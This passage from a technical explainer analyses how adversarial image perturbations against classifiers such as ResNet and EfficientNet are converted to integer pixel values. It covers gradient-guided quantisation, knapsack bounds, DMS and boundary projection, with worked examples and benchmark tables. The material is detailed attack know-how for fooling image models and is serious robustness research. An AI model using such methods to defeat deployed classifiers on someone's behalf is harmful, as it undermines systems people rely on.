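At λ = *r*, the two options have the same objective value, and the rule picks the upper integer. This is the low-loss option for a negative gradient entry but the low-distortion option for a positive one. A program should therefore treat λ = *r* as just past *r*, so that the value has moved.

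### Four pixel values worked by hand

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, an attack changes an image's four pixel values by *u* = (0.4, −0.3, 0.7, −0.6). The loss at the attacked image is −0.1, so the attack succeeds with floating-point pixel values. The gradient of the loss there is *g* = (−0.5, 0.4, −0.25, −0.2).

Rounding gives the final change (0, 0, 1, −1), with a squared distortion of 2. The displacement is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.3, −0.4), and its effect on the linearised loss is

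$$0.2 + 0.12 - 0.075 + 0.08 = 0.325$$

The linearised loss is now −0.1 + 0.325 = 0.225, so the rounded image fails.

At λ = 2 the rule compares 1 − 2⌈*u*⌉ with 2*g* for each value:

| Pixel value | *u* | *g* | 1 − 2⌈*u*⌉ | 2*g* | Final change | Ratio *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Third | 0.7 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 |
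| Fourth | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | none |

The first value is a tie, which the rule resolves upwards. The final change is (1, 0, 0, 0), with a squared distortion of 1, half that of the rounded image that failed. The displacement is (0.6, 0.3, −0.7, 0.6), which changes the linearised loss by −0.3 + 0.12 + 0.175 − 0.12 = −0.125. This brings the loss to −0.225, and the image succeeds.

Rounding chose the wrong level for three of the four values. It dropped the first change because 0.4 is less than one half, although the loss is more sensitive to that value than to any other. It kept the third change, where the gradient is only half as strong as at the first. It also enlarged the fourth change, which was already in a direction that raises the loss at the attacked image. The fourth value has no ratio because returning it to its original level improves both the loss and the size of the perturbation.

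The whole range of λ produces only four different images:

| λ | Final change | Squared distortion | Linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.275 |
| 2 to 2.5 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.225 |
| above 2.5 and below 4 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | −0.625 |
| 4 and above | (1, −1, 1, 0) | 3 | −0.875 |

In each row, the loss falls by the gradient entry of the value that just moved (0.5, then 0.4, then 0.25). Of the 16 combinations, only the original image has a squared distortion below 1, and its linearised loss is positive, so the second row is the best answer. The combination (0, −1, 0, 0) would also succeed at the same distortion, but its linearised loss is only −0.125.

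### Searching for the multiplier

The table for a real image has the same structure but many more rows. Sorting the ratios from smallest to largest gives the order in which pixel values switch from their low-distortion options. Each switch raises the distortion and lowers the linearised loss, so the attacker wants to stop at the first one that makes the image adversarial. Bonnet and colleagues call the ratio at that step λ*. Values of λ above the largest ratio produce the same image as the infinite-λ rule, so the attacker doesn't need to search them.

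Binary search finds the stopping point quickly by testing the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain that point, and repeating with what is left. In the four-value example, two tests are enough. The first, just past the smallest ratio, succeeds, and the second, with every value at its low-distortion option, fails.

If these tests used the linearised loss, the search would need no further runs of the classifier. But the approximation is sometimes poor, so an image with a negative linearised loss may still have a positive true loss. One remedy is to continue until the linearised loss is below zero by some margin, say below −0.2. Bonnet and colleagues considered this but found it difficult to choose a margin that would bring the true loss below zero with high probability.

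They therefore test the true loss. At each step of the binary search, they build the integer image for that λ, run the classifier on it, and check whether the rival class outscores the true class. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of *n*, and in their ImageNet experiments it never exceeded 18. This is consistent with binary search, which can cover a list of about 262,000 ratios in 18 tests. If the gradient takes about twice as much computation as one run of the classifier, the whole procedure is equivalent to about 20 runs. An attack that computes 100 gradients is equivalent to about 200 runs, so quantisation adds roughly a tenth to the computation.

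The gradient thus has a narrower role than the derivation suggests. It determines which option is selected for each pixel value at a given λ and ranks the values by how much they reduce the loss relative to the distortion they add, but it doesn't determine when the search stops. If all the gradient entries are twice too large, every predicted loss reduction is wrong, but the ranking is unchanged and the search still stops in the right place.

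Binary search assumes that every image in the list fails up to some point and every image after it succeeds. This always holds for the linearised loss, which falls at every step, but the true loss may dip below zero, rise above it, and fall again further down the list. Binary search will then still find a point where failure turns into success, but it may not be the earliest one, in which case the image will be more distorted than necessary.

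Bonnet and colleagues argue that if the infinite-λ rule fails to produce an adversarial image, every smaller λ must fail too. This is true only of the linearised loss. With the true loss, an image from a smaller λ could succeed even though the infinite-λ image fails. Trying a few intermediate values of λ before giving up would take little computation.

In the follow-up on detectability, Bonnet and colleagues run the binary search on λ instead of on a sorted list. They stop once two successive values of λ differ by less than 1,000. The threshold can be this large because gradient entries per pixel level are tiny. For example, an entry of 0.000005 with a cost of 1 gives a ratio of 200,000. They also report that the best λ varies widely between images, so one value can't be reused for all of them. A search through sorted ratios doesn't depend on the scale of λ, because it only uses positions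 in the list.

### The knapsack problem underneath

The weighted sum only approximates the discrete problem. Whether it leads to the best answer depends on a well-known problem in combinatorial optimisation.

Start with every pixel value at its low-distortion option and write *L*₀ for the linearised loss of that image. Let *z*ⱼ be 1 if value *j* moves to its low-loss option and 0 if it stays. The linearised problem is then

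$$\min \sum_{j\in J} |1-2\lceil u_j\rceil|\,z_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j\in J} |g_j|\,z_j > L_0, \qquad z_j \in \{0,1\}$$

This is a form of the 0-1 knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. Here the items are the pixel values that stay at their low-distortion options. Each item's value is the squared distortion it saves, and its weight is the loss reduction it gives up. The attacker can give up only a limited amount. In the four-value example, moving all three values in *J* would lower the loss by 1.15, and the attacker needs more than 0.275, so the values that stay must have gradient entries that add up to less than 0.875. The second and third add up to 0.65 and fit, but adding the first would exceed the limit.

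The general 0-1 knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly, but the version that matters most for small perturbations is easy. If the attack changed every pixel value by less than one level, all the costs equal 1. Minimising the total cost then means reaching a given loss reduction in the fewest moves, which is done by taking the largest gradient entries first. Sorting by ratio produces this order because *r* is 1/|*g*|. For such perturbations, the sorted list therefore contains the exact solution of the linearised two-option problem.

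With larger changes the costs differ, and sorting can miss the optimum. Suppose two pixel values are in *J* and the loss has to fall by more than 0.25. Moving the first has a cost of 1 and lowers the loss by 0.3, so its ratio of cost to loss reduction is about 3.33. Moving the second has a cost of 3 and lowers the loss by 1.0, so its ratio is 3. The second comes first in the sorted list and is enough by itself, so the search stops at a cost of 3, even though moving only the first would have been enough at a cost of 1. No choice of λ moves only the first value, because neither value moves when λ is below 3, only the second moves between 3 and 3.33, and both move above 3.33.

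Operations researchers worked out this behaviour long before adversarial images existed. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* shows that multipliers don't require a smooth problem and work on any set of candidates, including a discrete one. The article calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution. If an image minimises distortion plus λ times loss, no other candidate can have less distortion and an equal or lower loss, since its weighted sum would then be smaller. However, some problems have solutions that the method can't find. In the two-value example, 3 is the least distortion that reduces the loss by 1.0, but the attacker needed a smaller reduction.

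*A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* gives the exact condition for 0-1 integer problems. Multipliers can produce an optimal solution only if it is an extreme point, roughly a corner of the convex region that the constraints define. The missed answer in the example is not a corner. It lies slightly above the straight line from "move nothing" to "move the second value" on a plot of cost against loss reduction. At a reduction of 0.3, the line gives a cost of 0.9, but the actual cost is 1.

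For whole images, the error from sorting is negligible. If the attacker could move the last pixel value taken from the list by a fraction of a level, this would be a fractional knapsack problem, which sorting by ratio solves exactly. The best solution would take every earlier value in full and only as much of the last one as it needs. No whole-number selection can have less distortion than this, so the sorted list exceeds the true optimum by less than the distortion added by the last value it moves. If the attack changed no value by more than two levels, that is less than 3 units of squared distortion. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with a *d* of 0.3 has a squared distortion of about 13,500, so sorting adds at most about 0.02%.

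These guarantees show that the sorting step is nearly optimal, but only for the linearised loss and the two options around the attacked image. If the method performs badly on a real classifier, the cause must be the gradient, the restriction to two options, or the search for a crossing in a loss that does not fall steadily.

### A limit on the largest change

The same separation gives even simpler rules for the other two norms, and these rules can start from the original image without an earlier attack. Suppose the attacker may change every pixel value by at most *k* levels, where *k* is a whole number. With the gradient at the original image, the linearised problem is

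$$\min_{e\in\mathbb{Z}^n} \ L(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j e_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad |e_j| \le k$$

The limit applies to each pixel value separately, so changing one value doesn't affect how far the others can change. The linearised loss is lowest when each value moves *k* levels against the sign of its gradient entry, as in FGSM, which lowers it by *k* times the sum of all |*g*ⱼ|. A value that would leave the range from 0 to 255 stops at the end of the range, and a value with a zero gradient entry can stay unchanged. If no value is stopped at the end of the range, the smallest budget *k* that makes the linearised loss negative is the first whole number greater than *L*(*x*) divided by that sum.

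If *k* is whole, the best integer perturbation is also the best float perturbation, because a linear function over a box takes its lowest value at a corner and the corners of this box are integer images. With a budget of 1.5 levels, an attacker restricted to whole numbers could use only one level and would get two thirds of the linearised effect. The Euclidean limit is different because the best float perturbation is proportional to the gradient, and nearly all of its entries are fractions.

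For some simple classifiers, the sign rule is exact. Logistic regression chooses between two classes using a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the predicted probability rises or falls with that sum. Moving every value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum as much as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on digits altered by FGSM with a step of a quarter of the brightness range. That step is 63.75 levels, so an attacker limited to whole levels could move every value by 63 within the same budget.

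The Euclidean method can also include a cap on the largest change. The cap only removes options from individual pixel values, so each value can still be decided separately. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022) added a control of this kind to their quantisation in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*.

### A limit on the number of changes

In the third case, the attacker may change at most *K* pixel values, each by any amount within the allowed range. The linearised loss again lets the attacker consider each value separately. If *g* is positive, the best move is down to 0, which gains *g* times the current level. If *g* is negative, the best move is up to 255, which gains |*g*| times the difference between 255 and the current level. The attacker computes all *n* gains and changes the *K* pixel values with the largest ones.

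The largest gradient entries do not always give the largest gains. A pixel value of 250 with a gradient entry of −0.003 can rise by only five levels, for a gain of 0.015. A value of 200 with an entry of 0.001 can fall by 200 levels, for a gain of 0.2. If the limit applies to whole pixels, the attacker adds up the gains of the three colour channels and ranks the totals. If there is also a limit of *k* levels per value, the gain is *k*|*g*| wherever the range allows the full move, and ranking those values by gain is the same as ranking them by gradient size.

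Carlini and Wagner use this kind of ranking to eliminate pixels in their attack that minimises the number of changed pixels. They begin with every pixel available and run their Euclidean attack. They then multiply each pixel's entry in the gradient at the result by the amount the attack changed that pixel, which estimates its contribution. They permanently restore the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and run the attack again on the rest, repeating this until the attack can no longer succeed with the pixels that remain. They found that the simpler ranking, by the size of the change alone, left 1.5 times as many changed pixels. This supports the idea behind the quantisation rule, that the size of a change is a poor guide to its usefulness without the gradient.

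They also recompute the gradient after every round, unlike the one-step rule. A first-order approximation is much less accurate for changes of 100 or 200 levels than for the small changes made by quantisation, so a single ranking computed at the original image is far less reliable.

JSMA looks for pairs of pixels that raise the target class's score and lower the others when changed together, so its search does not split into one decision per value. It moves the selected values straight to 0 or 255. Carlini and Wagner put the work for a 299 by 299 colour image at 2³⁶ per step, whereas a ranking of single values would have about 268,000 entries. They could not run JSMA at that size, and when they removed the search over pairs to make it feasible, its success rate dropped dramatically.

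## How well does gradient-guided quantisation work?

When λ is tuned separately for each image, gradient-guided quantisation produces integer images that fool ordinary classifiers about as often as the original float perturbations do, with nearly the same distortion. Bonnet and colleagues found this in 2020 in tests on three classifiers, where rounding ruined most of the same perturbations. They also found that much of the advantage stronger attacks have in floats disappears when every attack must produce an integer image.

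### The design of the tests

The tests used the 1,000 ImageNet photographs from the NIPS 2017 competition and three versions of ResNet, a 2016 network design: ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 that its developers had trained on images attacked with PGD. These classified 84.1%, 92.7% and 69.1% of the unaltered photographs correctly, respectively. On the photographs they classified correctly, they gave the true class an average probability of 0.79, 0.88 and 0.60. The adversarially trained network was the least confident on unaltered photographs, so its resistance to attack must come from how little its predictions respond to changes in the pixels.

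Bonnet and colleagues ran FGSM, iterative FGSM, Euclidean PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. In the main experiments, they set no limit on computation, which allowed many iterations, very small steps and many values of ε. For the attacks with a preset distortion, they kept the smallest distortion that succeeded on each image. They plotted the share of images that each attack made adversarial with a distortion below *d*, for every value of *d*. A stronger attack's curve rises at a smaller *d*.

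### One attack, five versions

FGSM on ResNet-18, with steps of up to one level, gives the clearest comparison of the quantisation rules. At these step sizes, each pixel value can only stay at its original level or move to the next level in the direction of the attack.

| Version of FGSM | Result on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| Floats | success rises steadily with *d* |
| Rounding | almost no success until *d* is close to 1, then nearly 100% |
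| λ = 0 (least distortion) | the same as rounding |
| λ infinite (lowest linearised loss) | success concentrated around *d* = 0.7 |
| λ tuned for each image | at least as good as floats, and about 10 points better at *d* = 0.4 |

With λ = 0, quantisation restores the original image after any step smaller than one level, while a step of exactly one level makes almost every image adversarial. The infinite-λ rule ignores distortion, but it still returned about half the pixel values to their original level, because for those values the gradient at the attacked image had the opposite sign from the one FGSM had followed. The other half moved by a full level, so *d* was √0.5, or about 0.7.

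Tuning λ does better than the original float attack because float FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, however little the classifier depends on it. At a *d* of 0.4, that amount is 0.4 of a level. An integer image with the same *d* has at most 16% of its values changed, but the rule selects the ones with the largest gradient entries. The gain is larger on ResNet-50. Float FGSM needs a step of more than one level to fool the network on 90% of the images, whereas the quantised version fools it on more than 90% at a *d* of 0.5.

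### Stronger attacks and an adversarially trained network

The other three attacks already distribute their changes well, so quantisation has less to improve. On ResNet-18, all three performed slightly worse than with floats, and on ResNet-50 their curves hardly changed.

Quantisation did not weaken attacks on the adversarially trained network, which requires perturbations of several levels. The curves for iterative FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack stayed the same or improved. The FGSM curve rose in jumps. If the step is between two and three levels, for example, the rule can change each value only by two or three. At a step of exactly three, it must change each value by three, so the quantised and float curves meet. They meet at every whole number for the same reason, and the quantised curve is better in between.

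The same contrast appears in the four photographs on which Bonnet and colleagues had tested rounding. The table gives *d* for the rounded images and the versions with a tuned λ, both made from PGD attacks.

| Photograph | ResNet-50, rounded | ResNet-50, tuned λ | Adversarially trained, rounded | Adversarially trained, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23 | 0.32 | 7.16 | 6.91 |
| Baseball | 0.31 | 0.51 | 9.84 | 9.68 |
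| Zebra | 0.33 | 0.42 | 9.09 | 8.79 |
| School bus | 0.33 | 0.45 | 12.06 | 11.82 |

Gradient-guided quantisation with a tuned λ made all eight images adversarial, whereas rounding had worked only for the zebra on the adversarially trained network. On ResNet-50, the method needed 27% to 65% more distortion than the failed rounded images. On the adversarially trained network, it succeeded with 2% to 3% less distortion than rounding.

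In their 2022 journal article on the method, Bonnet and colleagues state that it adds no distortion. The 2020 curves support this for the adversarially trained network, but less firmly for the natural ones, because when perturbations are very small, a slight shift on a curve that runs from 0 to 1 can be a large relative increase. On ImageNet, boundary projection, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, needed an average *d* of about 0.08 with floats and 0.14 with integer images. This attack quantises differently, so the figures don't measure how much distortion the λ method adds. They do suggest that even careful quantisation can increase the distortion of the best float attacks.

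### How many pixel values does the attacker need?

For FGSM and PGD, Bonnet and colleagues counted how many pixel values were quantised to the option with the lower linearised loss. For some of these values, that option was also the one nearer to the original level, so the loss was reduced without extra distortion. Because of the tuned λ, the others were quantised to the option further from the original, which added distortion.

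| Classifier | FGSM: free | FGSM: at a cost | PGD: free | PGD: at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 29.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 4.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.0% | 4.8% | 26.5% | 3.7% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 27.8% | 13.9% | 21.3% | 16.7% |

For PGD on ResNet-18, the two shares add up to 30.6%. The remaining 69.4% of the values stayed at the option nearer to the original. Moving them would have lowered the linearised loss further, but the attack had already succeeded without them.

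If PGD changed every value by less than one level, the nearer option is always the original level, and only the 4.5% of values differ from the original image. In an image with 150,528 pixel values, about 6,800 change by one level each and *d* is about 0.21, so quantisation discards most of the attack's changes.

Bonnet and colleagues read the combined share as a sign of robustness, which increases from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 to the adversarially trained network. The share follows that order for FGSM, at 33.3%, 38.8% and 41.7%. For PGD it is 30.6% on ResNet-18 and 30.2% on ResNet-50, so it does not distinguish the two natural networks. The share of values moved at a cost is a better guide, as it is about three to four and a half times as large on the adversarially trained network as on the natural ones.

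### Why the ranking of attacks nearly disappears

On ResNet-18 with floating-point values, the four attacks ranked in their usual order: Carlini and Wagner's attack, PGD, iterative FGSM and FGSM. The first two were nearly tied because PGD used fine steps. The order was the same after quantisation, but the differences were tiny.

This is probably because the rule for a single pixel value ignores the exact size of any change smaller than one level. Much of the low float distortion in Carlini and Wagner's attack comes from careful adjustment of thousands of tiny changes, and quantisation discards that adjustment. Quantisation also replaces FGSM's crude uniform steps with a selection based on the gradient. Two attacks will therefore produce similar integer images if they push most pixel values in the same direction and end at points with similar gradients.

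This explanation applies only to small perturbations. On the adversarially trained network, where changes cover several levels, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack remained clearly stronger than both versions of FGSM. When Bonnet and colleagues limited every attack to 100 gradient computations, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack were about equal, though Carlini-Wagner was slightly better at low distortion and PGD was better from a *d* of about 4.

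Limited computation can also preserve the gaps between attacks on a natural network. In their follow-up paper on detectability, Bonnet and colleagues allowed each attack up to 200 iterations against EfficientNet-b0, a more recent natural classifier. After quantisation, the average norm was 84 for PGD, 97 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 286 for FGSM, with success rates between 88% and 90%. The two strong attacks had similar norms, though their order was the reverse of the float results on ResNet-18. FGSM needed about three times as much distortion, but a few difficult images that required steps of several levels may have raised its average.

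Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) found the same convergence among the strong attacks in *RoBIC*, a benchmark of classifier robustness. They applied the 2020 quantisation after each white-box attack and measured the *half-distortion*, the *d* at which an attack halves the classifier's original accuracy. On an EfficientNet, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and boundary projection all reached the same half-distortion given enough gradient computations. Boundary projection reached it fastest, with a step length that Maho and colleagues derived from the first-order approximation of the loss.

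The way an attack's output is converted to an integer image can also change which attack performs best. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, DDN, which can round at every step, needed only about a quarter of the distortion of PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack when each used 100 gradients. Zhang and colleagues rounded the outputs of those two attacks only at the end. When Bonnet and colleagues gave the other attacks gradient-guided quantisation, DDN did worse than both PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and on ResNet-50 it did worse than even iterative FGSM. The two comparisons used different networks and different settings for DDN, so the quantisation may not account for the whole reversal.

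A ranking based on float perturbations is therefore weak evidence about which attack produces the best image files, especially when the attacks differ by fractions of a level. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a newer benchmark, AttackBench, which ranks gradient-based attacks by how close they come to the smallest possible perturbation within a fixed number of passes through the network. If such a benchmark required integer images, the order could change. It would also have to count the passes used for quantisation, up to about 20, towards each attack's limit.

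### Quantising inside the attack

DDN's poor result led Bonnet and colleagues to put their own quantisation inside the attack. Each step of DDN moves the image along the gradient, then rescales the whole perturbation to a prescribed norm, the distortion budget. The next budget is 5% larger if the current image is not yet adversarial and 5% smaller if it is. The attack returns the least distorted adversarial image it found. The original integer version rounds at the end of each step, which changes the perturbation's norm so that it no longer matches the budget.

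The new version chooses λ to meet the budget. It sorts the pixel values by their ratios, as before, and moves them one after another to the option with the lower linearised loss. The distortion after each move is known exactly because it depends only on the whole-number changes. If the previous image was not adversarial, the search stops at the first position in the list where the distortion exceeds the budget. If it was adversarial, the search stops at the last position where the distortion is below the budget.

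The post-processing method uses λ to find the smallest distortion that is enough for success. Inside DDN, λ is instead used to lower the linearised loss as far as possible for a given distortion. This requires no extra runs of the classifier, because the gradient that DDN has already computed for the step also provides the ratios. A DDN attack with quantisation at every step therefore still takes one gradient computation per step.

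Bonnet and colleagues compared three versions of DDN on the natural and the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The original, which rounds at every step, performed worst. Running DDN in floats and quantising once at the end with a tuned λ was better, and choosing λ at every step was best. They present this as a proof of concept and give the results as curves, without averages or success rates.

The order of the three versions still shows that frequent quantisation helps only if the method is good enough. Zhang and colleagues had found that rounding at every step worked better than rounding at the end for their own attack. In DDN, however, one careful quantisation at the end worked better than careless rounding at every step.

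### Three networks in the follow-up

In the follow-up, Bonnet and colleagues attacked three networks with PGD and then quantised the adversarial images with the 2020 method. They used 1,000 ImageNet test images of 224 by 224 pixels and attacked only those the network classified correctly. The third network is an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

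| Network | Accuracy | Attack success | Mean distortion (norm) | *d* | Values changed, if each moves one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.0% | 97.2% | 81 | 0.21 | about 6,600 (4.4%) |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 82.8% | 88.0% | 88 | 0.23 | about 7,700 (5.1%) |
| EfficientNet with AdvProp | 84.3% | 71.8% | 112 | 0.29 | about 12,500 (8.3%) |

The last column is the square of the mean norm. For ResNet-50, 81² is 6,561, so an average perturbation has the same norm as one that changes only about 6,600 of the 150,528 pixel values, each by one level. For the natural EfficientNet, two other tables in the same paper give a mean of 84 instead of 88, which would correspond to about 7,100 values.

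Bonnet and colleagues were surprised that the more accurate networks were also harder to attack, since researchers often assume that making a network more robust makes it less accurate. The effect is modest compared with the effect of stronger adversarial training. Maho and colleagues tested 16 models and found half-distortions between 0.08 and 0.19 for 14 of them. The AdvProp network had 0.31, and a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with PGD had 2.56, but its accuracy was only 60.8%. Two ordinary ResNet-50s from different software libraries had 0.10 and 0.15, so the training procedure matters even when the architecture is the same.

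The two sets of results agree reasonably well. Maho and colleagues found that accuracy falls almost exactly exponentially with distortion, and for an exponential curve the mean distortion is the half-distortion divided by the natural logarithm of 2. For the ResNet-50 with a half-distortion of 0.15, this gives a mean *d* of 0.22, close to the 0.21 measured in the follow-up. The natural EfficientNet has a half-distortion of 0.17, which gives 0.25 against the measured 0.23. For the AdvProp network the formula gives 0.45, far above the measured 0.29. This gap would be expected if the follow-up averaged only successful attacks, because the 28% of images on which PGD failed were probably those that needed the largest perturbations. The mean of 112 would then understate this network's resistance.

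### Tests on newer models

All these measurements date from 2019 to 2021 and use convolutional image classifiers from that period or earlier. The papers that apply the method, including *RoBIC*, come from overlapping teams. No other group appears to have published a replication of the 2020 experiments, and there is no known test of the method on a model from 2025 or 2026. It is therefore uncertain whether the small loss compared with floats, or the nearly equal results of strong attacks, would hold for current models.

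Rounding still causes failures on newer systems. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacks models that process images together with text, and allows changes of up to eight levels per pixel value. Of its 120,000 attack results, 7,042 were optimised perturbations that disappeared completely when the images were stored in 8 bits. In such cases the λ rule could still give the attacker whole-level changes to choose from, ranked by their estimated effect on the model.

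## Which other methods produce integer images?

Gradient-guided quantisation is one of several ways to produce an adversarial image with integer pixel values. Carlini and Wagner repair rounded images one pixel value at a time, some attacks round at every iteration, and others search over integers from the start. These methods rely on the gradient to different degrees, so they also differ in how often they run the classifier and which errors they can correct.

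### Repairing a rounded image

Carlini and Wagner round the output of their attack and, if the rounded image is no longer adversarial, run a greedy search over the neighbouring integer images, changing one pixel value at a time. They report that this search never failed for any of their attacks, but they don't say how they choose which pixel value to change next.

The four-value example from the derivation of the λ rule shows how such a repair can work. Rounding gave the change (0, 0, 1, −1), with a linearised loss of 0.225. Raising the first value by one level lowers the loss by 0.5, more than any other single step from this image, so a greedy search takes that step and reaches −0.275. The attack now succeeds, but the squared distortion is 3, compared with 1 for the λ rule. The search can then return values to their original levels as long as the attack still works. Undoing the fourth change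 and then the third gives (1, 0, 0, 0), the same answer as the λ rule.

On a real image, the amount of computation depends on how the search finds its next step. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has up to 536,406 neighbours that differ from it by one level in one value, and running the classifier on all of them at every step would be impractical. One gradient computation ranks them all. Recomputing the gradient after each change also accounts for how earlier changes have altered the effect of the remaining ones, which a single ranking can't do.

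But changing one value at a time is slow when rounding has erased most of the perturbation. The λ method typically left several thousand altered pixel values in an ImageNet photograph. If rounding has nearly restored the original, a search that recomputes the gradient for every change could need thousands of gradients to alter that many values. Greedy repair works better when rounding has pushed an image only just back across the decision boundary.

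Bu and colleagues obtained the version with greedy search from Carlini and tested it on 200 MNIST digits. Without the search, 88% of the untargeted attacks and 75% of the targeted ones worked as integer images. With it, both rates were 100%, and the distortion did not increase. The implementation covered only MNIST, so the test doesn't show how long the search takes on photographs. Bu and colleagues also point out that the search uses gradients often, which makes it hard to combine with attacks that have no access to the network.

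### DMS: rounding by the sign of the gradient

DMS ("Do More Steps") needs only one gradient for its main step. Zhu and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, then round each pixel value up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The attacker wants to increase this loss, so the signs are the reverse of those for the classification loss *L*. The method is the λ rule with an infinite λ.

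The paper's notation makes this match hard to see. It writes the loss as *J*(*x*, *t*) and defines *t* as the wrong class that the attack has reached. Increasing the loss for that class would make the wrong class less likely, so the rule makes sense only if *J* is the loss for the true class. That loss is usually the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. With two classes, its gradient always has the opposite sign to the gradient of *L*, and the two rules agree on every pixel value. With more classes, they can disagree on some values because *L* also contains the probability of the rival class.

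Rounding by gradient sign always moves pixel values in the direction that lowers the linearised loss, so it preserves the attack and also acts as an extra FGSM step. If the fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this step averages half a level per pixel value. The root-mean-square displacement is then about 0.58 of a level, twice that of ordinary rounding.

Zhu and colleagues took 1,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs. They measured how many of the adversarial images generated from these still fooled the network after conversion to integers. The table shows their ImageNet results for two attacks on three convolutional networks. "Truncating" means dropping everything after the decimal point.

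| Network and attack | Rounding | Truncating | Gradient sign only | Full DMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, Carlini and Wagner | 24.6% | 82.0% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-50, Carlini and Wagner | 27.2% | 79.0% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| VGG16, Carlini and Wagner | 33.7% | 75.3% | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Inception-v3, PGD | 96.1% | 96.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, PGD | 96.7% | 96.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
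| VGG16, PGD | 95.5% | 95.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The gain is large for Carlini and Wagner's attack and only a few points for PGD, which had much less to lose from rounding.

Truncation also has a much higher success rate than rounding on Carlini and Wagner's attack, although it does not use the gradient. This is probably because it enlarges half of the changes. Suppose the attack has moved one pixel value from 100 to 99.7 and another from 100 to 100.3. Rounding returns both to 100. Truncation returns the second to 100 but lowers the first to 99, a full level in the direction the attack chose. If all the changes are small and about half of them are negative, truncation moves roughly half the pixel values by a full level, and *d* is about 0.7. Always rounding up enlarges the positive changes instead, and its success rates were nearly the same as those of truncation. Success rates alone are therefore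 a poor basis for comparing quantisation rules, because a rule can raise its success rate by adding distortion. The infinite-λ rule also does this, and tuning λ avoids it.

The pseudocode for DMS also updates the attacked image with the gradient before rounding it, but does not specify the size of this update. Some of the measured gain may come from this extra attack step.

The difference between the last two columns comes from a second stage, which runs only if the rounded image fails. It uses integrated gradients, which estimate how much each pixel value contributed to the change in the network's output between two images. The method averages the gradient along a straight line between the images and multiplies the average by the difference between them. Zhu and colleagues compare the failed image with a copy in which every value is one level higher, and add one level to the 20% of values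 with the highest estimates. They then repeat this with a copy one level lower, and subtract one level from the top 20%. In an image of 150,528 pixel values, each pass changes about 30,000 of them. If no value is in both groups, this stage alone displaces the image by a *d* of about 0.63.

A single gradient describes the loss at one point, but the pixel values then move by up to one level. Averaging addresses this weakness but needs several gradients for each direction, and the method does not search for a smaller set of changes that would be enough.

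DMS had a much smaller average advantage over the other conversions, about one percentage point, when the adversarial images had to fool a network other than the one attacked. Attacks designed to transfer between networks usually make larger changes to the image, and rounding only slightly weakens them.

### Rounding at every iteration

DMS and greedy repair both run after the attack ends. An attack that rounds at every iteration can use its next gradient to correct the rounding errors. Because that gradient is computed at an integer image, it reflects the combined effect of all the rounding errors so far, including interactions between pixel values that the linearised loss ignores.

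Frequent rounding can erase small changes. If an attack moves a pixel value by 0.3 of a level per step, three steps move it by 0.9, and rounding at the end gives a full level. Rounding after each step instead returns the value to its starting point every time. DDN rounds at the end of every iteration, so it can lose small changes this way, and the rounding also makes the distortion differ from its budget.

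The boundary projection attack of Zhang and colleagues adapts its steps to the rounding. It first follows the gradient in increasingly long steps until the classifier makes a mistake. On ImageNet this took an average of three iterations in runs of 20 and eight in runs of 100. The remaining iterations reduce the distortion, with steps that depend on whether the current image *y* fools the classifier.

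If it does, the attack aims for a smaller distortion ε, and the first-order approximation supplies the route. Let ĝ be the gradient at *y*, scaled to length 1. Every move at right angles to ĝ leaves the linearised loss unchanged, and these moves form a plane through *y*. The closest point of this plane to the original image *x* is *v* = *x* + *r*ĝ, where *r* is the component of the perturbation *y* − *x* along ĝ. The attack moves from *y* towards *v* and stops at distance ε from the original:

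$$z = v + \sqrt{\varepsilon^2 - r^2}\;\frac{y-v}{\|y-v\|}$$

If ε is smaller than the distance from *x* to *v*, the attack moves to *v*. The target distortion starts slightly above 70% of the current distortion, and this percentage rises towards 100% by the last iteration. DDN changes its budget by a constant 5% at each iteration.

If the current image does not fool the classifier, the attack allows a larger distortion and moves straight down the gradient until it reaches the new limit. The result may still not be adversarial, because the linearised loss may be inaccurate at that distance.

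The point *z* usually has fractional pixel values, so the attack still has to round them. When reducing the distortion, it tries different step lengths until the rounded image has the intended distortion, which takes only arithmetic on the pixel values and no extra runs of the classifier. When moving down the gradient, it lengthens any step with a norm below 0.1 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) to exactly 0.1, so that rounding does not erase the step.

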